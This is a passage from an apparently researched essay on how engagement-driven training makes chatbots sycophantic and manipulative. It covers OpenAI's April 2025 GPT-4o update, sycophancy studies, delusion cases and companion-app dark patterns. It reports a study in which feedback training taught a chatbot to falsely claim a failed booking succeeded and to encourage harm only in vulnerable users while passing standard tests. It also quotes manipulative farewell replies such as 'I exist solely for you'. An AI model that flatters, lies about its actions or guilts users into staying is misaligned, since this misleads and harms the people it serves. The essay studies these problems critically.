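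A smaller experiment showed how a habit can grow during training even when the reward does not favour it. The team removed all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, but the average number per reply rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps because the model was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversations.

### Changes in tone, test scores and wellbeing

The characters became more cheerful and obliging. Between the first version and the eighth, the share of replies with positive sentiment rose from 47% to 63%. The share that broke the character's instructions fell from 27% to 6% between the second version and the eighth, and the characters lectured less often. Many users would welcome these changes, but a rise in positive sentiment is not clearly an improvement, because it can come from warm replies to bad plans as well as to good news.

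Scores on standard tests fell at first. Version 7 scored 79.5% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 83.6% for the Llama model it came from. Scores also fell from 68.0% to 50.5% on difficult mathematics and from 86.0% to 66.6% on one of two coding tests. These losses came before the public launch, so training on live traffic cannot explain them. By version 14, the general knowledge score had recovered to 84.5% and the mathematics score had partly recovered to 58.7%, but the coding score had fallen further to 55.8%. Engagement training therefore did not steadily reduce the model's general knowledge, but these tests use neutral questions and do not measure whether a character will correct a user who is happy with a false belief.

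Nie and colleagues report no measure of users' wellbeing, which they mention only once, as one of the product's purposes. They tracked emojis, overlong paragraphs and needless refusals, but not whether people felt better after a conversation or had meant to stop earlier.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's best-known failure began with a reward signal like the ones Meta chose to keep out of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model since May 2024, added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

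The company concluded that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users instead of giving accurate answers or good advice. The updated model praised poor ideas, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

Nearly all the results were good before OpenAI released the version of ChatGPT that staff called HH. It did well on the company's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. For the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, four of whom said that users preferred HH's replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

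The main warning came from Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, whose members had talked to HH and thought it was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users. OpenAI's release process had no sycophancy test to check this impression against, although the company's published rules discouraged sycophancy and Anthropic had built such a test in 2022. Managers went with the A/B results, which OpenAI later described as "the wrong call".

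OpenAI finished releasing HH on Friday, 25 April. Complaints came quickly, and by Sunday night the company was changing the model's standing instructions to limit the flattery. On Monday it began returning users to the March version, which took about a day. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had appeared to criticise that version too, describing "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company kept the March version because going back further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding.

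Training on users' choices had started well before April. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that ChatGPT showed people pairs of replies millions of times a day and that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices. Early versions that relied heavily on this method were hardly better at science or reasoning, but they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where people vote between two models' answers. Some employees warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), an excerpt of the same article, quotes someone who worked on the model as saying the method gave daily active users a "'wow' bump".

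These accounts don't show that OpenAI rewarded its model for time spent or return visits. The company rewarded the model for users' approval during training, and considered return visits when comparing finished versions. A company could therefore remove every thumbs-up from its training data and still favour flattery by releasing whichever version brings people back most often.

HH and Meta's version 12 also failed in different ways. Version 12 scored well on the reward model, but users did not like it, and the A/B test exposed the problem. Users in the test did like HH, so the A/B results favoured it, because a measure of use cannot detect a fault that makes people use the product more.

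Both newspaper investigations rely partly on anonymous employees, but OpenAI's account confirms the click-based signal, the favourable A/B test and the testers' doubts. It does not mention users returning daily to HH, though it lists "usage patterns" among what its A/B tests track. It is less certain how much of the flattery came from the clicks, because the update combined several changes, including to the model's memory of past chats, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment.

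### OpenAI's usage goals after the rollback

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B results look good, and to take its testers' impressions more seriously. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less effusive. Many users found it cold, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

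By October OpenAI was worried about growth. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. In December Altman declared a "code red". Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that this put improvements to ChatGPT ahead of work on advertising and AI agents. In his memo he asked for "better use of user signals", the kind of data that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic.

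OpenAI had also wanted a billion weekly users by the end of 2025. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) says the company missed that target. 문's *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성* (2026) says it announced reaching a billion only at the end of July 2026.

In defence of tracking retention, OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong told the New York Times that the company pays attention to whether people return "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". This is a fair reason to look at retention, though people can also keep returning to a product after much of its benefit has gone. OpenAI also says that it changed its training to stop user feedback from having too much influence and that it balances this feedback with expert review, but outsiders can't check how much weight each now has.

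It is also not obvious that the company should ignore what users ask for. Fortune (2026) reports that when people pleaded with OpenAI in early 2026 not to shut down GPT-4o, the company said it had considered their liking for the model's warmth when developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It also let users choose a friendlier tone. A person who picks a warm tone from a menu has at least chosen it, which users of HH had not.

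A company with usage goals can be slow to adopt a proposal that would reduce use. In March 2025, OpenAI's safety researchers suggested nudging people in very long sessions to take a break. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some colleagues thought the study behind the idea was too small and not rigorous enough, and that the company adopted it only months later, after reports of severe effects on some users. The colleagues' doubts may have been reasonable, but a favourable A/B test was enough for OpenAI to release HH to hundreds of millions of people.

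### An experiment with simulated users

A few months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what happens when users' approval is the only reward, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with a small version of Meta's Llama 3 that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers treated the best and worst ratings as thumbs-up and thumbs-down, trained the chatbot on the results, then collected new conversations and repeated the process.

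The experiments covered four situations, and harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When simulated users in therapy-like chats wanted to take drugs, steal or be violent, the chatbot came to encourage them. When users were unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time, it left out the drawbacks. It agreed with political opinions, however extreme.

In the fourth situation, a user asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Admitting the error earned bad ratings. The chatbot began to claim that the booking had gone through or to question whether the trip was a good idea.

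Williams and colleagues then made the therapy users more realistic by having most of them reward sound advice and only 2% reward encouragement to do harm. The chatbot learned to use background information about each user to tell the two groups apart. It encouraged the 2% to do harm and gave everyone else appropriate advice. In the main version of the test, the background information suggested that the 2% were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the chatbot still targeted them when the researchers removed those hints.

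Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often gave the harmful chatbots much the same scores after training as before, and the scores of the chatbot that targeted 2% of users did not change at all. Audits such as *DarkBench* send the same prompts to every model without posing as a vulnerable person, so they could miss behaviour that appears only with such people.

The researchers tried two kinds of remedy. First, they mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, making up as much as three-quarters of it. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved scores on standard tests, so the chatbot looked safer than it was. They also had another model screen the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped, though no version of the filter worked best everywhere. In the booking task, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about success, but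 the chatbot learned to talk users out of the booking instead, which the filter was worse at recognising.

Some parts of the experiment apply to real products better than others. The researchers wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward harmful replies, so the results can't show how many real people would do so. They concede that one setup, in which users try something harmful and end up pleased, is unrealistic. The chatbot also had a single source of reward, whereas OpenAI combines several and Meta relied mainly on trained annotators. Nobody has shown that a deployed chatbot has learned to single out vulnerable users in this way.

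The experiment does show that ordinary training can quickly teach a model to find and exploit such a weakness if it exists, despite earlier safety training. The same thing happened with models from Google's Gemma 2 family, so the result was not specific to one model. The GPT-4o update provides some of the missing evidence about real people, since enough of them liked flattery for it to get through an A/B test. Deployed assistants may also have far more information about their users than the test chatbot did, because many store past conversations.

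Companies can find out whether any of this is happening much more easily than outside researchers can. When a new version raises engagement, they could check whether the increase comes from most users or from a small group whose use has risen sharply, and have people read a sample of that group's conversations before the release.

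## Agreement and flattery in chatbot answers

The flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update was so crude that users complained within days. Milder sycophancy is harder to notice and much more common. Two economists who compared 102 chatbot models in 2026 found it in every one.

### How ratings can reward agreement

A user might ask a chatbot, "Antibiotics clear up a cold faster, so how do I get my doctor to prescribe some?" The chatbot could reply, "Sorry you're feeling rough! Tell your doctor how long you've been ill and how much work you're missing, then ask directly for a course." Or it could reply, "Antibiotics won't help, because they kill bacteria and colds come from viruses. Rest and paracetamol should ease the symptoms."

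Correcting the user's misconception is the better answer, but some raters will choose the reply that agrees with it. A few share the misconception, and others find the reply kinder or like that it answers the question as asked. If 60 out of 100 raters prefer the agreeing reply, a reward model trained by the Bradley-Terry method, which Meta used for its characters, will score it about 0.41 points above the correction, because that gap corresponds to a 60% chance of being chosen.

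Reinforcement learning on these scores usually includes a penalty for drifting too far from the chatbot's original behaviour. If these are the only two replies, the ideal result is:

$$\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{1-p_{\text{after}}} = \frac{p_{\text{before}}}{1-p_{\text{before}}} \times e^{\beta\,(r_{\text{agree}} - r_{\text{correct}})}$$

Here *p* is the probability of the agreeing reply, *r* is a reply's score and β is how strongly training favours high-scoring replies. If the chatbot agreed 30% of the time before training, it will agree 39% of the time when β is 1 and 76% of the time when β is 5. Training with a high β can therefore turn a modest majority among raters into a much stronger tendency to agree. If 60 raters had preferred the correction instead, training with β at 5 would have reduced agreement to 5%.

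Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this result. They also show that if a chatbot almost never drafts the agreeing reply before RLHF, it will still rarely do so afterwards. In the example, a starting rate of 0.1% would rise only to about 0.8%.

Researchers tested how often real reward models favour agreement by adding a user's wrong belief to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers had a chatbot write several drafts and kept the highest-scoring one, it agreed with the user more often on those questions and less often on the rest, as the theory predicts.

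The human preferences used to train reward models favour agreement less consistently than critics sometimes suggest. Sharma and colleagues (2023) compared pairs of replies from Anthropic's training data on 23 features in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which reply people preferred, but people also preferred truthful replies. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three preference datasets and checked whether the user's claim was valid. The preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the preference for validation was often largest where agreement was appropriate.

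Shapira and colleagues suspect that ratings favour agreement more when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, because that person is likely to share the answer's mistake. They haven't tested this. If they are right, thumbs-up clicks from users, which OpenAI added to GPT-4o's training, would favour agreement more than ratings from independent annotators do.

### Measuring sycophancy about facts, work and conduct

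Agreement with false claims is the easiest kind of sycophancy to measure because the correct answers are known. Researchers ask a question neutrally, then ask it again with a hint such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". The neutral version provides a baseline, so extra errors in the second version come from the hint. In another test, researchers dispute the chatbot's correct answers and count how often it abandons them.

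A user's persistence can also affect whether a chatbot agrees. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study of seven models in which a user kept insisting on one false statement. The most resistant model accepted the statement in 0.08% of its replies and the least resistant in 12.3%. Some models switched back and forth between accepting and rejecting it.

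Praise for poor work can't be checked against a correct answer, so researchers keep the work the same and change what the user says about it. If a chatbot admires a poem when the user loves it and finds fault with the same poem when the user doesn't, its praise depends on the user's opinion. Readers can also judge a whole conversation. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) presents an eight-item questionnaire, developed with 877 participants, that covers uncritical agreement, excitement and obsequiousness (excessive flattery and eagerness to please).

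Researchers usually measure whether chatbots endorse bad conduct by comparing their answers with other people's judgement. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had judged all the writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writers 51% of the time on average. The Decoder gives the example of someone who left their rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The top Reddit reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

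The study's best-known figure is that AI affirms users' actions 49% more often than humans do. This appears to be an average of percentage-point gaps rather than a relative increase, because one of the human rates it uses is zero, and a percentage increase from zero can't be calculated. Cheng and colleagues also counted only replies that clearly took a side. On that basis, models endorsed 47% of statements about harmful acts such as forging a signature, but typically only about 1,400 of the 6,560 replies took a side. As a share of all replies, the rate would be closer to 10%.

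In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested 102 models, including some of the leading ones as of September 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They gave each model 30 decision problems twice, with the user leaning one way and then the other. On average, every model gave more arguments for whichever side the user already favoured. The researchers found no significant trend towards more or less sycophancy by this measure since 2024.

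### What flattering advice does to people's decisions

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own over eight rounds with a chatbot that either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. Afterwards, people who had talked to the endorsing version rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than the other group did. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

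The effects were larger in the other two experiments, in which people imagined being in somebody else's conflict and read a single reply. Participants' belief that they were right rose by 1.6 to 2.1 points, and their willingness to make amends fell by 1.0 to 1.3. In an exploratory analysis of the letters participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those written after candid advice contained an apology or admission of fault, compared with 50% of those written after flattering advice.

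The experiments had no neutral chatbot for comparison, because people tended to read neutral replies as mild approval. The experiments therefore measured the gap between endorsement and criticism. Some of that gap may come from criticism making people reconsider, rather than from flattery making them stubborn.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal dilemmas with it 12 times over three weeks. The neutral chatbot offered several perspectives, and a second model removed any validating language from its responses.

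By the end of the experiment, people with the flattering chatbot were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7). They were also almost as inclined to ask the chatbot for personal advice as to ask friends and family. Both differences were about 0.2 standard deviations, which is small compared with how much people vary. The flattering chatbot did not reduce the time they spent with others or make them less intellectually humble. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, one flattering conversation did not make participants blame the other person in a conflict any more than a neutral conversation did.

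The political evidence has a similar gap between deliberately flattering chatbots and ordinary ones. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people. According to Hedrih's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (2026), the first experiment assigned 1,083 Americans to discuss gun control with a GPT-4o chatbot that validated their views, one that questioned them or one with no special instructions. A fourth group talked to a chatbot about cats and dogs.

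Chatbots that validated people's attitudes made those attitudes more extreme and more certain, and chatbots that questioned them did the reverse. The shift came mainly from a one-sided choice of facts, whereas validation made the conversation enjoyable. But Conlon and Schwardmann point out that the standard chatbots in these experiments had no effect on political attitudes. People who talked to the validating chatbots also rated themselves further above average in qualities such as intelligence and empathy. This effect did not appear in the three-week study, which tested for it.

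Conlon and Schwardmann's own experiment is the strongest evidence against the idea that everyday flattery pushes people to extremes. They gave 1,500 participants ten decisions each, from a set of 30 that included investing money, sharing it with a stranger and forecasting the stock market. Participants said which way they leaned, then either decided alone or consulted a chatbot first. The standard chatbot offered 63% more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it. Even so, participants who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after consulting it than those who decided alone.

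Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% expected people to move further apart. The two groups instead moved closer together, apparently because even slanted advice contained useful facts and some counterarguments, and many users allowed for the slant. When the chatbot was told to flatter more, the groups no longer moved significantly closer together, though they didn't move apart either. So flattery made the advice worse, but at ordinary levels it did not outweigh the information. This may not apply to a quarrel with a sister, where the chatbot gets only one side of the story and has few facts to add.

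### How people rate flattering and candid answers

The experiments suggest that people often trust a flattering chatbot more, even when it gives worse advice, though the result depends on what it is compared with. If people could tell that the advice was worse, they would trust the chatbot less, and companies would have a reason to fix it.

| Experiment | Alternative to the flattering chatbot | Ratings of the flattering chatbot |
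|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, real conflicts | One that disapproved of the user's conduct | Higher by 0.46 points for quality, 0.43 to 0.45 for trust and 0.61 for likelihood of returning |
| Rathje and colleagues, politics | One that challenged the user's beliefs | Preferred, and seen as unbiased, while the challenging one seemed highly biased |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, one conversation (391 people) | A neutral one | Better at emotional support and at recognising strengths, with no significant difference in practical advice |
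| Ibrahim and colleagues, free choice (500 people) | A neutral one and a challenging one | 54.6% most wanted to continue with it |
| Conlon and Schwardmann, decisions | A standard one that already leaned the user's way | Slightly less useful (by 0.07 points) and less enjoyable (by 0.03) |

People prefer a chatbot that takes their side to one that opposes them. But they don't seem to want ever more flattery, and Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that today's models may already supply about as much as users like. This weakens the prediction that competition will make chatbots steadily more sycophantic, but it also gives companies little reason to make them less so.

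The extra trust in the flattering chatbots is a problem because it was unjustified. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study often described them as "objective", "fair" or "honest", although the chatbots were repeating the participants' own views. People who considered the adviser more objective were also more influenced by flattery. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) cites separate research finding that users are unlikely to notice sycophancy. By contrast, in the free choice between three chatbots, people who picked the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. Those who picked the flattering one mostly said it understood them best and was easy to talk to.

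Agreement may influence users more than open flattery does. Readers in the study by Rehani and colleagues viewed obsequious chatbots unfavourably but liked excited ones. Conlon and Schwardmann found that the share of supporting arguments predicted people's decisions better than flattering language did, and they cite an experiment by Sun and Wang in which agreement without flattery increased trust. If a company removes only the praise, users could therefore trust its chatbot more even though it is no more honest.

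Lowering people's trust in a flattering chatbot does not necessarily reduce its influence. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a flattering chatbot. Some saw a banner throughout the chat warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warning reduced trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but it did not detectably change how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. A small benefit remains possible, because the margin of error on how right people felt extends to about 0.2 standard deviations. A label that said only that the chatbot was an AI had no measurable effect.

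All these experiments asked people whether they would return, but people who say they will may not do so. OpenAI's A/B test of the flattering GPT-4o update is better evidence of actual behaviour, though what is known about it comes from employees' accounts. Ratings from real conversations support the same conclusion. Particle.news' *New Studies Find Sycophantic Chatbots Boost User Certainty as Disempowerment Cases Rise* reports on an analysis of 1.5 million Claude conversations, in which users gave better ratings to chats that might undermine their judgement.

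### Chatbots that confirm delusions

The most serious reports concern people who went on talking to a chatbot while it confirmed a delusion. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) summarises cases that the New York Times documented. One man suspected he was living in a false reality, and ChatGPT encouraged the idea. It told him to stop taking his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication and take more ketamine, and said he could jump off a 19-storey building and fly if he believed it hard enough. Another man, diagnosed with bipolar disorder and schizophrenia, developed a romantic relationship with the chatbot. His behaviour became erratic, and he died after charging at police officers with a knife.

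By November 2025 the newspaper had identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died (The Decoder, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*). In 2026 researchers analysed the chats of delusional users and found that chatbots frequently reinforced the users' beliefs, including dangerous ones (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*).

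A surviving chat log is good evidence of what the chatbot wrote, which in some of these cases is damning in itself, but it can't establish what would have happened without the chatbot. Psychosis often begins with no chatbot involved, and someone who is becoming unwell may talk to one for hours because of the illness. A collection of cases also can't show how common the problem is. Journalists hear about the worst outcomes, while people who recovered, or whom a chatbot persuaded to see a doctor, have less reason to contact a newspaper.

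The analysis of a large sample of ordinary Claude conversations found signs of distorted beliefs about reality in about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with a million conversations a day would have about 770 like this, though many would be much milder than the cases in the news. Readers also can't tell from the rate whether the chatbot caused the distortion.

Repeated agreement from a chatbot could plausibly build up into a delusion. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a mathematical model by Kartik Chandra and colleagues in which a sycophantic chatbot can lead even a perfectly rational person into one. As a simpler example, suppose a man thinks there is a 1% chance that his neighbours are spying on him, and treats each agreeing reply as evidence that doubles the odds. After ten such replies, he will put the chance at 91%. If he knew that the chatbot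 would have agreed with anything, he should not count the replies as evidence and should stay at 1%. The participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment seem to have discounted their chatbot's replies somewhat in this way, though those who used AI less often were swayed more by its slant. Someone in the middle of a psychotic episode may be unable to discount the replies at all.

### When validation helps

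Agreement is not always a fault. A woman who wrongly blames herself for her father's death may need to hear that she did nothing wrong, and a chatbot that tells her so is both accurate and kind. People in the three-week study felt better after talking to the flattering chatbot than to the neutral one, and over time they increasingly felt that it understood them.

These benefits did not extend to the rest of their lives. The flattering chatbot did no more for their emotional wellbeing than the other two, and they felt no better understood by the people around them. Comfort in the moment may still be worth having for its own sake, particularly for someone with nobody else to talk to, though the main results did not differ for people with weaker social ties.

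Rehani and colleagues found that readers who considered a chatbot sycophantic also tended to consider it empathetic, and they worry that the warmth people want may make it sycophantic. An experiment by Cheng and colleagues, which varied tone and content separately, was more encouraging. Whether the reply endorsed people's conduct affected how right they felt and how willing they were to make amends, but a warm, human-like tone did not.

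A chatbot could acknowledge a user's feelings and still disagree with them, for example by writing, "That evening obviously hurt you, and I still think you should apologise for reading her messages." Getting a model to do this reliably is hard because models trained to be warm also tend to become less accurate.

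## Human-like cues and messages that keep users in a conversation

A chatbot can keep people talking, even without agreeing with them, by writing as if it would be sorry to see them leave. Companion apps do this most openly. When a user says it's time to log off, the character may reply that it exists only for them, or describe grabbing them by the arm.

### How human-like cues could lead to attachment

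A human-like cue is a feature that encourages users to treat software as a person. Some cues are part of the interface, such as a voice, an avatar or the pulsing dots that suggest somebody is typing. Others are in the text, such as a detail from last week's conversation or a claim to have missed the user.

According to the usual explanation, people respond to human-like cues with the habits they use on one another, such as politeness. After enough friendly exchanges, they feel close to the chatbot and start to confide in it. The chatbot can then use what they confide to reply more personally, which makes them feel closer still.

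*Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns* (Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) summarises decades of research showing that people are polite to computers, apply gender stereotypes to them and share something personal after the computer has "shared" something first. People often deny doing this and insist that they know it is a machine. In *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), Michal Luria, who co-wrote the CDT list of dark patterns, says that almost all users know they are talking to AI, but that this "doesn't change how our brain works in response." Even very crude cues can have this effect. In the 1990s people grew attached to the Tamagotchi, a toy with a digital creature that died if its owner neglected it.

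Evidence that the cues make people feel close is weaker. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes research in which Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked the assistant below all their human relationships. The difference may be due to Replika's design, but it may also arise because people who want a relationship choose Replika.

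Users' accounts give a better idea of how particular cues work. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had been in a romantic relationship with a chatbot. Thirteen also shared excerpts from their chats. One participant had tried to leave the companion app Kindroid but went back because its characters could wave and move their mouths as they talked. Another felt that her companion cared about her because it would suddenly mention a small detail from days before. A third thought of her Replika as a tool until it replied "you have me" when she told it she was worried about staying single.

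The same cues don't always work. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) describe giving nine colleagues at a Japanese company a companion called Lita, which had a personality, remembered facts about them and started conversations. After about a month, six of the nine described it as "someone I don't really know yet", and one called it a drifting ghost. The participants had taken part at a colleague's request and were not looking for a companion, which probably matters more than any detail of the design.

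Lita also showed how little users can tell about the system behind a cue. Users rated its memory of past conversations fairly highly, at 67% of the scale, and that memory did work. But the other two of its three memory systems, which were supposed to build up a picture of each user and of Lita itself, had never stored anything, because the software looked for spaces between words and Japanese text has none. Users still rated Lita's understanding of their interests at the middle of the scale. A company could therefore advertise a companion that "gets to know you" without its customers being able to check whether it does.

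Users who feel close to a chatbot may plausibly confide in it more, and some chatbots seem to encourage this. Hiniker and colleagues found chatbots that treated mundane remarks as brave confessions and then promised never to judge. The researchers did not measure whether users then revealed more.

### What researchers found inside companion apps

*Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined five popular companion apps in detail: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. In November 2025, one researcher followed a script on each app that included signing up, trying the free features, subscribing and cancelling. The researcher also stayed away for 4 and then 25 hours to see what the app would send. Two researchers then annotated each recording separately and compared the results.

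Researchers recorded 276 dark patterns and 171 human-like features. The most common human-like feature, with 61 entries, was a character's supposed feelings or bodily states, followed by physical actions such as going out for coffee. Paradot's characters have jobs and home cities. Replika's keep a diary of what they "did" while the user was away, and some of its entries seem to prompt the user to talk about personal matters.

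These counts show what a new user is likely to encounter, but not how it affects them. They also depend on how many screens an app has, so having 58 human-like features to Linky's 18 does not mean Paradot is three times as manipulative. The annotators disagreed about only 5 of the 171 human-like features. They disagreed more often about miscellaneous dark patterns, where they had to decide when ordinary marketing becomes manipulation. Many people like human-like characters. In a small sample of app store reviews, reviewers praised the feature more often than they complained about it.

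Hiniker and colleagues focus on what chatbots write. They describe seven relationship-based deceptive patterns, which they define as designs that "exploit the human impulse to build and tend relationships" for the product's benefit and to the user's detriment.

| Pattern | What it exploits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Baiting | The wish to defend oneself and make up after a quarrel | A companion accuses the user of secretly liking someone else |
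| Isolating | The wish for closeness | A chatbot complains that parents always "get in the way" |
| Manufacturing intimacy | The wish to be understood | A chatbot "blushes" at an ordinary remark |
| Endless coaxing | The habit of keeping a conversation going | A user mentions a curfew and reads that a few more minutes won't hurt |
| Soliciting care | Empathy | "Please don't forget me", in the middle of a cheerful chat |
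| Excessive validation | The wish for reassurance | A chatbot recasts giving up easily as a strength |
| Gaslighting | Trust in authority and in people one is close to | A Character.AI persona advises a user to stop taking her medication and lie to her parents about it |

The examples come from interviews with people in romantic relationships with AI, the complete ChatGPT histories of 85 teenagers and young adults, and the researchers' own conversations with Character.AI personas. The paper gives no figures for how often each pattern occurs. Several of the commercial motives it gives are hypothetical, such as charging extra for a companion that shares its secrets.

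Some of the examples look less like design decisions than they first appear. One woman began a relationship with Claude after it added an acknowledgement to an essay. Chen and Hiniker quote the line as "Thanks to my human partner", where "partner" could simply mean a collaborator. Hiniker and colleagues, apparently describing the same incident, quote it as "human romantic partner", which rules out that reading.

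The most alarming case in the interviews is a companion that threatened suicide when a woman wanted to break up with it. Another user had based the character on someone with a mental illness in a novel, so the model may have been playing the character as written. No chatbot should threaten suicide to keep a user, even in character. But the case is weak evidence for Chen and Hiniker's broader conclusion that companies design companions to retain users.

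### Six ways to answer a goodbye

*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* advises designers to let conversations end naturally, without jealousy, neediness or distress. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), Julian De Freitas, who studies marketing at Harvard Business School, and two colleagues tested how far companion apps follow this advice and what happens when they don't. Chen and Hiniker still cited the study as a preprint in September 2026.

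The researchers first checked how often people say goodbye to a chatbot. On three apps, between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations contained a farewell. People were more likely to say goodbye after longer conversations.

The researchers then audited six apps. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, then the researchers sent a farewell from a prepared list, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the app's reply. They did this 200 times per app. The paper's abstract calls these "real farewells", but no real user was leaving. Two of the researchers sorted the replies by hand.

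When users said goodbye, PolyBuzz answered with emotional manipulation 59% of the time, Talkie 57%, Replika 31%, Character.AI 26.5% and Chai 13.5%. Flourish, a mental wellbeing app, never did. The widely quoted average of 37.4% excludes Flourish; including it lowers the average to 31.2%. Most people leave without saying goodbye, so if the 37.4% average held in everyday use, roughly 4 to 9 in every 100 conversations would end with such a reply.

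To test whether the replies work, the team had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a GPT-4 chatbot that imitated a companion app. Each participant then sent a farewell and received either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones, chosen at random. They could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. The table shows the average behaviour after each reply and how common each tactic was among the manipulative replies in the audit. The shares total more than 100% because some replies used several tactics.

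| Tactic | Share in audit | Reply tested | Messages | Seconds | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (neutral) | – | "Goodbye and take care. I hope you have a calm and peaceful day" | 0.23 | 16 | 2.5 |
| Fear of missing out | 16% | "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 3.60 | 98 | 17.4 |
| Physical restraint | 13% | "\*Grabs you by the arm before you can leave\* 'No, you're not going.'" | 1.59 | 63 | 16.1 |
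| Pressure to respond | 20% | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave? I didn't even get an answer!" | 1.46 | 55 | 13.8 |
| Premature exit | 34% | "You're leaving already? We were just starting to get to know each other!" | 0.98 | 43 | 10.5 |
| Emotional neglect | 21% | "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 | 9.9 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | 3% | Not tested | – | – | – |

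Every tactic the team tested produced more engagement than the neutral reply on all three measures. The paper's headline finding is that manipulative farewells raise engagement "by up to 14x". That figure is the increase in messages sent after the fear-of-missing-out reply. Users sent an average of 3.60 messages after that reply and 0.23 after the neutral one, so the total was nearly 16 times as high. The multiple is so large mainly because hardly anyone writes again after a neutral reply. In absolute terms, people sent three or four short messages instead of none and stayed about 80 seconds longer.

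This is strong evidence that a chatbot's reply to a goodbye can delay someone's departure, but weaker evidence about which tactic works best, because each tactic was tested with only one sentence. The neutral reply also closed the conversation, while the others left something to answer, so a harmless question might have kept people a little longer too. The participants were paid, and they had first encountered Jessie only 15 minutes earlier.

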